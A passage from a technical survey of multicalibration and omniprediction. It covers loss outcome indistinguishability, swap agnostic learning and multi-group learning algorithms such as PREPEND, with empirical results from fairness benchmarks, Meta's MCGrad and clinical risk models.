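Multicalibration is thus sufficient for omniprediction. *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and Reingold, 2023) called it a "glaring question" whether multicalibration is also necessary. In October 2026, *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta and colleagues) showed that it is not, because omniprediction does not even imply accuracy in expectation, a weaker condition than either calibration or multiaccuracy.

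The proof depends on a theorem about predictors that lie between two others. Suppose q is an omnipredictor with error ε and, for every record x, r(x) lies between q(x) and the true probability p*(x). Then r is also an omnipredictor with error ε for the same class and losses. r(x) may equal p*(x) for some records and q(x) for others.

To see why, fix a loss and a record with q < r ≤ p*. (The case in which p* lies below is the mirror image.) Let a be the best action for the prediction q, and b the best action for r. If the true probability were v, choosing a instead of b would cost an additional

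D(v) = v(ℓ(1, a) − ℓ(1, b)) + (1 − v)(ℓ(0, a) − ℓ(0, b)).

D is linear in v. It is at most 0 at v = q, where a is the best action, and at least 0 at v = r, where b is the best action. Since D does not fall from q to r, it does not fall from r to p* either, so D(p*) is at least 0. Switching from a to b therefore does not raise the expected loss at the true probability. Averaged over all records, r does at least as well as q under every loss, so r competes with C because q does.

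For a decision with a cut-off, the theorem is almost obvious, because a prediction that moves towards the true probability without passing it can't cross the cut-off in the wrong direction. Suppose a lender approves applicants with a prediction of at least 0.6, and one applicant's prediction moves from 0.5 to 0.7 while the true probability is 0.9. The decision changes from rejection to approval, which is correct, since 0.9 is above the cut-off. If the cut-off were 0.8, the same move would not change the decision.

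Correcting only some of the predictions can make their average wrong. If q differs from p* by α on average, then either the predictions that are too low or those that are too high contribute at least α/2 of that difference. Leaving that set unchanged and replacing every other prediction with p*(x) gives an omnipredictor whose average prediction is off by at least α/2. In the earlier parity example, the constant prediction 1/2 is multicalibrated on the single-bit rules and differs from p* by 1/2 everywhere. Correcting it only on strings with an odd number of ones gives the earlier omnipredictor, whose average prediction was 3/4 instead of 1/2.

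The same construction works for any class C for which some yes-or-no outcome is very hard to predict. Such an outcome must exist if the rules in C have short descriptions and the population is varied enough, because there are so many possible outcome functions. For an omnipredictor of this kind to be efficiently computable, a somewhat richer class must be able to compute one of these hard functions. This is plausible but unproven for most classes. The parity example doesn't need the assumption because its function is simple. Because absolute loss is among the losses covered, neither calibration nor multiaccuracy is necessary for agnostic learning either, though the two together are sufficient.

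Such an omnipredictor doesn't guarantee that a user's actual loss will match the loss implied by its predictions. In the parity example, suppose missing a case adds 3 to the loss and a false alarm adds 1, so the user raises an alarm at any prediction of 1/4 or more. The predictions are 1 or 1/2, so the user raises an alarm for every record. If the predictions were correct, half of the alarms for even strings would be false, and the expected loss over the whole population would be 0.25. In fact, all of them are false, so the loss is 0.5. This is still much better than any single-bit rule in C, each of which has a loss of 1, but it is twice the loss that the predictions implied.

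### Loss OI requires calibrated multiaccuracy

Loss outcome indistinguishability, or loss OI, rules out this mismatch. It is outcome indistinguishability for tests built from a loss ℓ and a rule c in C. Each test measures how much more the rule loses than a user of the predictor:

ℓ(y, c(x)) − ℓ(y, k_ℓ(p(x))).

A predictor satisfies loss OI with error α if the average of every such difference changes by at most α when simulated outcomes replace the real ones. This implies omniprediction. The simulated outcomes are drawn from p, so the user's actions are the best possible for them and the average difference is at least 0. With real outcomes the average difference is then at least −α, so the user's average loss is at most α more than that of c.

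Loss OI splits into two familiar conditions. Write ∂ℓ(t) for ℓ(1, t) − ℓ(0, t), the amount by which the outcome changes the loss of the action t. Because y is 0 or 1, the loss ℓ(y, t) equals ℓ(0, t) + y·∂ℓ(t). The gap between the real and the simulated loss of a rule c is therefore

E[∂ℓ(c(x))(y − p(x))],

which is a multiaccuracy error for the function ∂ℓ(c(x)). For the user, the gap is E[∂ℓ(k_ℓ(p(x)))(y − p(x))], a calibration error whose weights depend only on the prediction. If both gaps are small, so is their difference, and loss OI holds. The 2022 paper that introduced loss OI proved this direction.

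How strict the first condition is depends on the loss. For squared loss, ∂ℓ(t) is 1 − 2t, and for logistic loss it is −t, so multiaccuracy on C and the constants is enough to meet the condition. If C contains only yes-or-no rules, ∂ℓ(c(x)) takes at most two values and is a linear function of c(x) for any loss. Calibrated multiaccuracy on such a class therefore gives omniprediction for all bounded losses, convex or not, without multicalibration. But for real-valued rules and the loss (y − t)⁴, ∂ℓ(t) is 1 − 4t + 6t² − 4t³, so the predictor must be multiaccurate on a cubic function of c(x).

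In *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, Casacuberta and colleagues proved the converse, that loss OI implies both conditions. They assume that C contains the constant rules and that the loss has a neutral action, one whose loss is the same for both outcomes. For squared loss, the neutral action is 1/2. In the test that compares the user with the neutral action, replacing real outcomes with simulated ones changes only the user's loss, so loss OI bounds that change by α. For any other rule c, the change in loss is at most the change in the test that compares the user with c plus the change in the user's loss, or 2α. If a loss has no neutral action, subtracting a multiple of y creates one without affecting which action is best.

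The calibration in this equivalence is only as strict as the losses require. If squared loss is the only loss in the family, it only requires that E[(1 − 2p(x))(y − p(x))] be small. For all bounded proper losses, which reward reporting the true probability, it corresponds to a limit on the total error on each interval of predictions. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan and colleagues) credits this result to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025). A modest sample is enough to estimate the error on intervals, but no finite sample is enough to estimate the ECE of an arbitrary predictor. The choice of measure also explains why calibrated multiaccuracy seemed to need more data than agnostic learning. Gibbs and Tibshirani used the ECE. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim used the weaker calibration on intervals and, as Casacuberta and colleagues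 note, achieved loss OI for proper losses with the optimal number of examples.

Most algorithms for omniprediction work by achieving loss OI or multicalibration. Omniprediction is less restrictive than either property, so Casacuberta and colleagues suggest that these algorithms may do more work than necessary. The extra work does help a user who also wants to know in advance how large the losses will be.

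### When the comparison changes with the prediction

Strengthening the loss guarantee can also make multicalibration necessary. In swap agnostic learning, which Gopalan and colleagues introduced, an adversary sees the finished predictor and picks a separate rule from C for each predicted value. The predictor must compete with this patchwork:

E[ℓ(y, p(x))] ≤ Σ_v Pr[p(x) = v] · min over c in C of E[ℓ(y, c(x)) | p(x) = v] + ε.

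Ordinary agnostic learning compares a predictor only with single rules applied to the whole population. In the example with S, T and savings accounts, let C contain all linear functions of group membership and account ownership. Least squares over C gives the original predictor, which takes the values 0.2 and 0.8 and has a squared loss of 0.16. No linear rule does better, so it is a perfect agnostic learner for squared loss. But an adversary who may use a different linear rule for each predicted value can predict 0.4 for S and 0 for T among the people at 0.2, and 0.6 for S and 1 for T among the people at 0.8. This lowers the loss to 0.12, so the predictor fails the swap condition for every ε below 0.04.

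Swap omniprediction gives the adversary even more freedom, since the loss may also differ from one predicted value to the next. Nevertheless, Gopalan and colleagues prove that three properties are equivalent, up to polynomial changes in the error:

- swap multicalibration on C
- swap omniprediction for C and all suitably bounded convex losses
- swap agnostic learning for squared loss alone, with C enlarged to include small weighted sums of its rules.

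Multicalibration implies swap omniprediction by the earlier proof, which treats each predicted value separately and so still holds when the rule or the loss changes between values. The converse uses squared loss, which swap omniprediction covers as a special case. Suppose that, among people with the prediction v, some rule c has an average product β with the errors y − v. The adversary can then use v + βc(x), which lowers their squared loss by at least β². If the total gain is at most ε, the average of β² over all predicted values is at most ε, so the average of β is at most √ε.

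Controlling squared loss is thus enough to control every convex loss, but only in the swap version. For example, the misleading parity predictor is an omnipredictor but not a swap agnostic learner, because on the strings where it predicts 1/2, the adversary can predict 0 and incur no loss. Since ordinary and swap multicalibration are nearly the same, existing multicalibration algorithms achieve all three properties.

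Gopalan and colleagues also show that neither loss OI nor swap omniprediction implies the other. The least-squares predictor above satisfies loss OI for squared loss and linear rules, since it is calibrated and multiaccurate on them, but it fails the swap condition. The constant prediction 1/2 is a swap omnipredictor for convex losses, because it is multicalibrated on the earlier rule that gave 1/4 to people with the outcome and 0 or 1/2 to the others. Under the convex loss (y − t)⁴, however, that rule has a loss of about 0.174 on real outcomes and 0.221 on simulated ones, so loss OI fails by 0.047. A swap version of loss OI, in which the loss and the rule may depend on the prediction, implies both loss OI and swap omniprediction. It is equivalent to swap multicalibration on the functions ∂ℓ(c(x)) if the family of losses includes squared loss.

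### Which property implies which

The table leaves out small changes in the error terms and assumes that C contains the constant rules. The symbol α stands for the highest correlation in C.

| Property of the predictor | What it implies | What it does not imply |
|---|---|---|
| Agnostic guarantee for 0-1 loss, after a cut-off | – | Accuracy in expectation |
| Calibration | Accuracy in expectation; no surprises and no regrets | Any correlation with the outcomes |
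| Multiaccuracy | Accuracy in expectation; a correlation of at least 2α − 1 | Any correlation if α ≤ 1/2 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy | Agnostic guarantee for 0-1 loss; loss OI for squared loss | Multicalibration |
| Omniprediction for convex losses | Agnostic guarantee for each of these losses | Accuracy in expectation |
| Loss OI | Omniprediction for the same losses; a form of calibrated multiaccuracy | Swap omniprediction |
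| Multicalibration | Calibrated multiaccuracy; swap omniprediction for convex losses | Loss OI for every convex loss |
| Swap agnostic learning for squared loss | Multicalibration | Loss OI for every convex loss |
| Swap loss OI | Loss OI; swap omniprediction | Predictions close to p* |

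## Matching the best rule within each group

In swap agnostic learning, the rule that a predictor must match may change with the predicted value. The agnostic guarantee can also be strengthened by letting that rule change with the group. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, use a collection G of groups and a separate class H of rules. A predictor p meets their standard if

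L(p | g) ≤ min over h in H of L(h | g) + ε for every group g in G,

where L(p | g) is the average loss among the members of g. If G contains the whole population, this includes the ordinary agnostic guarantee. A learner must achieve it with probability at least 1 − δ for all groups that make up at least a share γ of the population.

If the groups don't overlap, the learner can train a separate rule for each. When groups overlap, the best rule for one group may disagree with the best rule for another about people who belong to both. Suppose 300 people belong to group A, group B or both.

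| | Only in A | In both | Only in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Number with the outcome | 90 | 40 | 10 |

Let H contain only two rules, one that predicts yes for everyone and one that predicts no for everyone. Predicting yes is wrong for 35 percent of A and 75 percent of B, while predicting no is wrong for 65 percent of A and 25 percent of B. Neither rule is good for both groups, but a predictor outside H can be. Among the people in both groups, 40 percent have the outcome, so predicting no is better for them whether we count them in A or in B. In general, applying a cut-off of 1/2 to the true probabilities p* minimises the 0-1 loss for each record, and therefore for every group at once.

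### Losses that set groups against each other

This argument requires a group's loss to be an average of its members' losses. It can fail when the loss from one person's answer depends on who else is in the group. Rothblum and Yona credit Blum and Lykouris with an example, the average of the false positive and false negative rates. In a group where nearly everyone has the outcome, a few false positives make up a large share of the people without it, so someone whose probability is 1/2 should get a no. In a group where hardly anyone has the outcome, the same person should get a yes. If many such people belong to both groups, no predictor can match the best rule in both.

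Rothblum and Yona add an example in which the loss also penalises different answers for similar people. The population has three records:

- 80 percent belong only to group U and do not have the outcome.
- 10 percent belong to both U and V and have it.
- 10 percent belong only to V and have it.

The first two records count as similar. Let a group's loss be 0.1 times its error rate plus 0.9 times the probability that two random members are similar but get different answers. V's loss is 0 if everyone in V gets a yes, and at least 0.05 if the shared record gets a no. U's loss is 0.011 if everyone in U gets a no, and at least 0.089 if the shared record gets a yes. So whichever answer the shared record gets, one group's loss is at least 0.05 above its minimum.

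Rothblum and Yona also characterise the losses that always allow a solution, assuming that each individual record has one best prediction. These are the losses we can minimise on any population by choosing each record's prediction using only that record and its outcome probability. Squared loss and 0-1 loss qualify. Calibration error also qualifies because predicting p* reduces it to zero in every group, even though it is not an average over individuals.

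### From tests to decision lists

For such losses, if a sample can estimate them, Rothblum and Yona obtain the predictor through outcome indistinguishability (OI). They build a test for each group g and rule h. The test takes the records, outcomes and predictions of many people, and outputs 1 if acting on the predictions did about as well as h among the members of g. Rothblum's *Indistinguishable Predictions and Multi-Group Fair Learning* gives a short proof that applies the argument for loss OI inside each group. Acting on the predictions does at least as well as h on simulated outcomes, so a predictor that is OI for these tests must do nearly as well as h on real ones.

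The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of |G| and |H|, but it is large. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, give it as about 1/(ε⁸δ⁴γ) and propose simpler methods for losses that average over individuals.

Their algorithm PREPEND builds a decision list. It starts with the rule that has the lowest loss on the whole sample. It then looks for a group g and a rule h such that h has a loss on g at least ε lower than the current list does, and puts the pair at the front of the list. The prediction for a new person comes from the rule paired with the first group in the list that contains them. With ε = 0.05, PREPEND takes two steps on groups A and B.

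| Decision list | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No to everyone | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.467 |
| Yes in A, otherwise no | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.267 |
| No in B, otherwise yes in A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.200 |

The first step helps A but harms B, because the people in both groups now get a yes. The second step repairs the harm to B and also lowers the error in A to 0.25, below the 0.35 of the best rule in H.

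A new pair changes the answers only inside its own group. If each group makes up at least γ of the population, each step lowers the overall loss by at least γε, so the process must end with at most 1/(γε) pairs. In the example, the first step lowers the error in A by 0.3, and A is two thirds of the population, so the overall error falls by 0.2. Sorting the pairs by the size of each group and the loss of each rule on it can't replace the search, because Tosh and Hsu construct two populations for which all these figures agree but no single list works for both.

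The list's length also determines how much data PREPEND needs. The logarithm of the number of possible lists is about log(|G||H|)/(γε), and estimating all their losses to within ε takes about 1/ε² times as many examples from each group. Since a group may supply only a fraction γ of the sample, the total is of order

log(|G||H|/δ)/(ε³γ²).

A second method by Tosh and Hsu lowers the number of examples needed to log(|G||H|/δ)/(ε²γ). It treats each pair (g, h) as an expert that makes predictions only for members of g, and adjusts the experts' weights as it goes through the sample. Apart from the log|G| term, a learner would need this many examples even for a single group of share γ known in advance. For ε = γ = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the second method needs 1,000 examples and PREPEND needs 100,000. The OI route needs a billion, multiplied by a further 1/δ⁴, though it also covers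 more general losses. The second method's drawbacks are that its predictor is randomized and that it must store a weight for every pair.

If every group has a rule in H that is never wrong on it, about 1/(εγ) examples are enough. The learner fits a rule to each group and predicts by majority vote among the rules for the groups that contain the person. Each fitted rule correctly labels every example in its group, so the vote correctly labels the whole sample.

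### Low loss without calibration, and the reverse

If H is weak, a predictor can match the best rule in every group and still give misleading probabilities. In the earlier savings account example, the original predictor was off by 0.2 at both of its values in group T, so its squared loss there is 0.04. If H contains only constant predictions, the best rule for T has a loss of 0.25, so the predictor easily meets the requirement for T. Rothblum and Yona warn that someone who wanted to discriminate against a group could fill H with rules that are bad for that group, or delete the features that define the group.

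Such errors must be smaller when the class H is stronger. If H contains a rule that equals p* on a group, any predictor whose squared loss on that group is within ε of the minimum has a calibration error of at most √ε there, or 0.1 for ε = 0.01.

Conversely, the constant prediction of 0.5 is calibrated in both S and T. But in T, the rule that predicts 1 for people with an account and 0 for the others is never wrong. If H contains this rule, the constant prediction misses the multi-group guarantee by 0.25.

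### When multicalibration is enough

Multicalibration gives low loss in each group if its class contains the product g(x)h(x) for every group g and rule h. This product equals h inside the group and 0 outside. In T, for instance, the product of the group and the account rule picks out the members with an account. Their outcome rate is 1, so a constant prediction of 0.5 is not multicalibrated on this product.

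People outside g contribute nothing to the error of a product, so a small error on all products means the predictor is nearly multicalibrated on H among the members of g. In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan and colleagues prove that conditioning on a group of share γ raises the error from α to at most α(1 + M)/γ, where M is the largest absolute value of any rule. The earlier theorem about convex losses then applies inside the group. For absolute loss, with M = 1 and α = 0.001, the excess loss is at most 0.04 in a group that makes up 10 percent of the population. In a 1 percent group the bound is 0.4, which is a very weak guarantee.

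The enlarged class can be a familiar one, such as decision trees. If trees of depth 3 describe the groups and H consists of trees of depth 4, trees of depth 7 include all the products. The user can also choose the loss after training, and can choose a different one for each group. Gopalan and colleagues give the example of age groups that react differently to the same treatment. PREPEND and the OI tests, by contrast, are built for one loss, which does not have to be convex.

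For 0-1 loss, calibration within each group and multiaccuracy on the products are enough, without full multicalibration, because the argument for the whole population also works within a group. Multiaccuracy alone is again too weak. Tosh and Hsu show that its guarantee for a group is useful only when some rule in H has a small error on that group.

### Nested groups and very large classes

PREPEND produces a short, readable output but needs more data than necessary, while the method with experts needs less data but produces an output that is harder to read. *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (Deng and Hsu, 2024) gives an algorithm that avoids this trade-off when any two groups are either disjoint or nested, as when one divides a population by race, then sex, then age. The algorithm starts with the best rule for everyone and works down the hierarchy. A smaller group gets its own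 rule only if that rule beats the inherited one by a margin that depends on the number of examples in the group. This change also lowers the loss on every larger group that contains it and doesn't affect disjoint groups, so it can't undo earlier progress. The algorithm outputs an ordinary decision tree whose excess loss in a group with n_g examples is of order √(log(|G||H|)/n_g), the same as for the method with experts.

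On twelve sets of US census data, the tree did as well as PREPEND or better on almost all groups. In one income task, PREPEND mostly used rules fitted to small subgroups, while the tree often kept the rule of a larger group. Deng and Hsu suspect that the small subgroups had too few examples.

Other work removes the need to list all groups and rules. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) extends the faster rate of about 1/ε, which applies when each group has a perfect rule, to infinite collections of groups with finite VC dimension. The learner looks for any labelling that fits the sample and, on each group, agrees with some rule in H. Finding such a labelling is NP-hard in general, even when there are few groups and fitting a rule to a single group is easy.

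In October 2026, Okoroafor's *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* established how much data the general problem requires when a learner can reach the classes only through empirical risk minimization. If each group's excess loss, weighted by the group's share, must be at most ε, about (d_G + d_H)/ε² examples are enough, where d_G and d_H are the VC dimensions of the two classes. Under mild conditions on the classes, no learner can use substantially fewer, even with unlimited computation. Restricting the learner to empirical risk minimization therefore doesn't increase the data needed here, whereas for multicalibration it can increase it by a factor of 1/ε. The requirement also lacks the 1/ε³ term that appears for multicalibration. With d_G + d_H = 100 and ε = 0.01, the learner needs on the order of a million examples, as many as ordinary agnostic learning with a class of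 dimension 100. However, the bound on the number of minimization calls is of order (d_G + d_H)²/ε⁴, or a trillion in this case.

Each call must also find the best group and the best rule jointly. Okoroafor proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient procedure can in general solve this joint search problem by optimising over groups and rules separately. The joint search is unnecessary if each person belongs to at most k groups and the learner can list those groups. The groups' shares of the population then add up to at most k, so at most k/ε groups have a share of ε or more, and smaller groups can't have a weighted error above ε. The learner can find the larger groups in a sample, fit one rule to each, and combine the rules with the experts method. This takes at most 2k/ε calls. If groups are defined by combinations of values of ten attributes, k = 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and ε = 0.01 needs at most about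 200,000 calls. For collections without such a limit, it is still open whether a learner that searches groups and rules separately can reach the optimal rate without solving the joint search problem.

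## What experiments and deployed systems show

The guarantees so far come from proofs, and the algorithms that achieve them need data that could instead be used to train a better model. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how wrong ordinarily trained predictors are about groups. Experiments have often found little to correct in modest datasets with few groups, but more in larger datasets with more groups.

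### When low loss already gives calibrated groups

If a predictor has an average error on a group, its training loss could be lower. As with weak learners, if a test with values between −1 and 1 has an average product β with the errors y − p(x), a simple correction lowers the squared loss by at least β². So if no such correction lowers the loss by more than 0.0001, every test in the class has an average product of at most 0.01 with the errors. When the tests can use the prediction as well as the record, this condition is multicalibration. A similar argument works for log loss, the usual choice for neural networks.

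A predictor with the lowest loss in its class has this property only if the corrected predictor also belongs to the class. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum of the entries in a record through an S-shaped curve. If one entry records whether someone belongs to a group, the model with the lowest log loss has the right average prediction for that group, so it is multiaccurate. But it cannot make corrections that depend on its own predictions, and it may not even be calibrated overall. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single number x, which is spread evenly between −3 and 1 for the half of the population without the outcome and between −1 and 3 for the half with it. The true probability is 1/2 wherever the two ranges overlap, but the best S-shaped curve rises from about 0.19 to 0.81 there.

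Neural networks are more flexible, because a larger network can contain a smaller one together with its correction. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) bases a theorem on this. The tests are networks with k nodes. If a network with n nodes fails a test, a network with n + k + 2 nodes can compute the corrected predictions. The lowest loss achievable with n nodes lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as n grows, so adding k + 2 nodes can lower it by more than α for at most (k + 2)/α values of n. At every other size, a network whose loss is within ε of the minimum has an error of at most √(α + ε) on every test.

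For k = 100 and α = 0.0001, a network with the lowest possible loss has an error of at most 0.01 at all but at most about a million sizes. A small penalty on each node avoids these exceptions. Błasiok and colleagues show that such exceptions do occur for a simpler class, predictors that read only a limited number of entries. Suppose the outcome is the majority of nine random bits, each +1 or −1. Any predictor that reads at most eight of them ignores some bit, and the average product of that bit and the prediction error is 0.137, so minimizing the loss fails at every size up to eight.

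The theorem assumes unlimited data and computation, and does not cover any actual training algorithm. It also weights errors by group size, which leaves small groups unprotected. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that minimizing loss automatically produces fairness.

A low loss on the training data is not enough to ensure good calibration either. According to the paper on proper losses, an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated because they fitted small training sets almost perfectly, which made their training loss a poor guide to their loss on new images. *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) gives a calibration guarantee for training with a standard penalty against complex models, but the guarantee covers only the population as a whole, not the groups within it.

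A more accurate model can have larger group errors. In a simulation by Ye and Li, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, often had a lower squared loss than a linear model but larger average errors on groups defined by sex and ethnicity. Fitting the linear model forces its errors to average zero on every group that has its own input variable. When Ye and Li removed those variables, the linear model's group errors grew.

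### A benchmark on nine datasets

In 2024, Hansen and colleagues published the first broad comparison of ordinary training with multicalibration algorithms. They used five tabular datasets about people, on subjects such as income, credit default and mortgages, along with two text datasets and two image datasets. For each dataset they chose between 10 and 20 overlapping groups, such as Black women or product reviews that mention books, each making up more than 0.5 percent of the data. On the tabular datasets alone, they trained over 1,000 models and ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times with different settings.

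One of these algorithms was the correction loop of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, and the other was a family of methods by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao that treats multicalibration as a two-player game. Hansen and colleagues also tried plain recalibration, which ignores groups. One such method, isotonic regression, replaces each prediction with its value on a fitted curve that never decreases. The table shows the worst group's calibration error, measured with a smoothed version of the ECE, on a survey of medical visits called MEPS.

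| Model | Ordinary training | Correction loop | Two-player method | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

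Neither multicalibration algorithm significantly improved the first three models, which were already well calibrated overall. The last three had much more room to improve. Yet the correction loop ended with the same error and the same accuracy, 83.5 percent, whichever model it started from, probably because the best setting used all of the training data for the correction, so the original model contributed nothing. About 17 percent of people in this dataset have the outcome, so predicting "no" for everyone would be right about 83 percent of the time. The corrected predictions were better calibrated on the worst group, but as yes-or-no answers they were hardly more accurate than predicting "no" for everyone.

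On three of the other tabular datasets, the best multicalibration algorithm lowered the worst group's error by at most 0.01 for models that were already calibrated, but on the mortgage data it lowered that error by 0.03 to 0.07. A second set of groups led to largely the same conclusions.

Multicalibration helped more with texts and images. The correction loop lowered the worst group's error in five of six experiments, such as from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that classifies images of tissue. On product reviews, the error fell from 0.094 to 0.047, but accuracy also fell, from 86.7 to 84.8 percent. Isotonic regression helped in four of the six experiments. For a language model that detects toxic comments, it lowered the worst group's error from 0.060 to 0.032, while both multicalibration algorithms lowered it only to 0.043.

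Holding out data for the correction leaves less for training. For neural networks on the mortgage data, the worst group's error was lowest when Hansen and colleagues held out 40 percent of the training data for the correction. Accuracy was highest when they held out 10 percent, about 2 percentage points above its level at 40 percent. Using the same data for training and correction usually did not help, and on the credit default data it raised the worst group's error by 0.05 to 0.1 for many models. The best settings varied so much between datasets that a user would have to search for them each time, which took one to two hours for a typical set of 100,000 examples. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend trying plain recalibration first and checking the groups afterwards.

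### Noise in small groups

Some of the errors measured in the benchmark may be due to chance. MEPS has about 11,000 records, so a group with 0.5 percent of them has 55 members. Their outcome rate has a standard error of about 0.05, and the standard error is larger on the test set, which contains only some of them. The largest error among 10 to 20 groups can be considerable even if every predicted probability is correct.

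*Measuring multi-calibration* shows how badly this can distort a comparison. The study predicted whether each of 134,094 Californian households owned a tablet computer. To create groups, it repeatedly picked an attribute at random and kept the households on one side of its median, which gave up to 1,000 groups of at least ten households. Within each group, it sorted the households by prediction and added up the errors y − p(x) over every interval of predictions. The group's score was the largest absolute total divided by the number of households in the group.

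Isotonic regression lowered the whole population's score from 0.057 to 0.004, about what chance alone would produce. The highest score of any group rose from 0.41 to 0.53, but those scores came from tiny groups, for which chance alone would give about 0.2. When the study scaled each group's score by its expected fluctuation, leaving the whole population's score unchanged, the maximum fell from 0.057 to 0.017. That is still about six times the whole population's expected fluctuation. Among 1,000 independent groups with correct predictions, the largest scaled score would typically be about four times that fluctuation. So plain recalibration removed most of the error but probably not all.

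Scaling also changes which errors count as large. When the outcome rate is near 1/2, an error of 0.01 in a group of 100,000 is about six times the expected fluctuation, while an error of 0.2 in a group of 100 is about four times. The scaled measure therefore ranks the first error as worse, although the second harms each member far more. The measure is useful for judging how strong the evidence of error is, but a regulator also needs to know the size of the error.

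### Larger datasets and systems in use

*MCGrad*, from a team mostly at Meta, presents an algorithm that doesn't need a list of groups. In each round, it trains a set of decision trees on the records and outcomes, with the current prediction added to each record. A tree can then correct the predictions for, say, people under 30 whose current prediction is above 0.7. The next round uses the corrected predictions instead. The algorithm stops when the log loss on held-out data no longer falls, so it may make no corrections at all.

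The researchers tested it on 11 public datasets with up to 3.2 million records, starting from a logistic regression on each. They measured the largest scaled error separately over a long list of automatically generated groups and over the groups Hansen and colleagues had defined. The table shows the average reduction in this error. "Single-round trees" is an earlier method that trains one set of shallow trees and takes the list of groups as input.

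| Method | Generated groups | Groups from the 2024 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| Single-round trees | 12% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |
| Correction loop | 1% | 36% |

The methods that correct listed groups did much better on those groups than on the others. MCGrad did about equally well on both sets of groups, and its log loss also improved. With only one round instead of several, its largest error more than doubled on six of the datasets.

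The researchers say that their results contradict two findings of the 2024 benchmark, that isotonic regression is often competitive and that multicalibration may reduce accuracy. But the two studies differ in several ways. Hansen and colleagues measured the size of the worst group's error, and their tabular datasets about people had at most about 200,000 records. The Meta study measured the strength of the evidence for an error, which grows with the square root of the group's size if the error is fixed. On MEPS, where the groups are small, the largest scaled error was only 3.9 before any correction, and MCGrad lowered it by just 3 percent. The Meta study also chose the correction loop's settings from only four options, whereas Hansen and colleagues searched much more widely. The Meta results are good evidence that large datasets contain group errors that plain recalibration misses, but weaker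 evidence about how much those errors matter.

Meta has used MCGrad on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second, so speed is essential. In a test with 1,000 groups, MCGrad took about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with about 5,000 for the correction loop. On one platform, Meta ran live experiments on 27 models that already used Platt scaling, a simple recalibration with an S-shaped curve. MCGrad performed significantly better on 24 of them, and Meta switched those models to MCGrad.

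On a second platform, the researchers compared 120 models with and without MCGrad. MCGrad improved log loss for 89 percent of them and overall calibration error for 86 percent. The median model's log loss fell by 1.4 percent and its calibration error by 54 percent. In a later round with 65 models, log loss improved for 80 percent, but calibration error rose by a quarter or more for about a tenth of the models. The researchers inspected a sample of the models that got worse and attributed most cases to mistakes by the models' owners, such as testing on data from a different population than the training data.

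These production figures show that a multicalibration algorithm can run at this scale without usually harming accuracy, but none of them measures errors on particular groups of users. MCGrad also adds a further stage of training with decision trees, which alone could have improved many models. The researchers report that many engineers struggled to say which groups mattered and adopted the method only if it worked without tuning.

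### Clinical risk scores

Medicine was an early area of use for multicalibration. In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Barda and colleagues needed a model of the risk of death but had no records of individual patients with the disease. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* (2020) describes how they used multicalibration to adjust a baseline model so that its predictions matched the published death rates for each age group and sex. This correction needed only group rates, not individual outcomes, but any error in the published rates would have passed into the predictions. They had also planned to include groups with particular illnesses, but dropped them because they doubted the quality of the published figures, which left few groups to match.

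*Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a 2026 review, describes the design of a larger study by Barda and colleagues from 2021. They recalibrated two established scores, one for heart disease and stroke and one for bone fractures, with data on 1.02 million and 1.12 million people. The groups combined age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history, and each had at least 5,000 members. At a risk of 5 percent, the observed rate in a group of 5,000 has a standard error of only 0.3 percentage points, so noise is a much smaller problem than in the public benchmarks. The researchers held out 30 percent of the data for testing, but these people belonged to the same Israeli health organisation as the rest, so the test could not show whether the correction would hold elsewhere.

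*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* set stricter targets in 2025, with a tolerance of 0.01 for groups as small as 0.1 percent of patients. Such targets are hard to verify because estimating a rate near 1/2 with a standard error of 0.01 requires 2,500 group members, which for the smallest groups means a sample of 2.5 million patients. Checking each predicted value within a group to the same precision would require even more.

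Simpler methods can be enough in hospitals too. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* examined a model in use at a large New York health system. Logistic recalibration, which fits only a slope and a constant, improved calibration overall and across patient groups. The study compared this method with shifting all predictions by a constant but did not test a multicalibration algorithm, so it does not show whether multicalibration would have done better.

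### Faces, language models and missing labels

According to Błasiok and colleagues' paper on large networks, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou showed in 2019 that enforcing multiaccuracy, a weaker condition than multicalibration, made image classifiers perform better on demographic groups. Retraining only a network's last layer with log loss is enough for multiaccuracy on the features that layer receives. The reason is the same as for logistic regression, because the last layer is also a weighted sum followed by an S-shaped curve.

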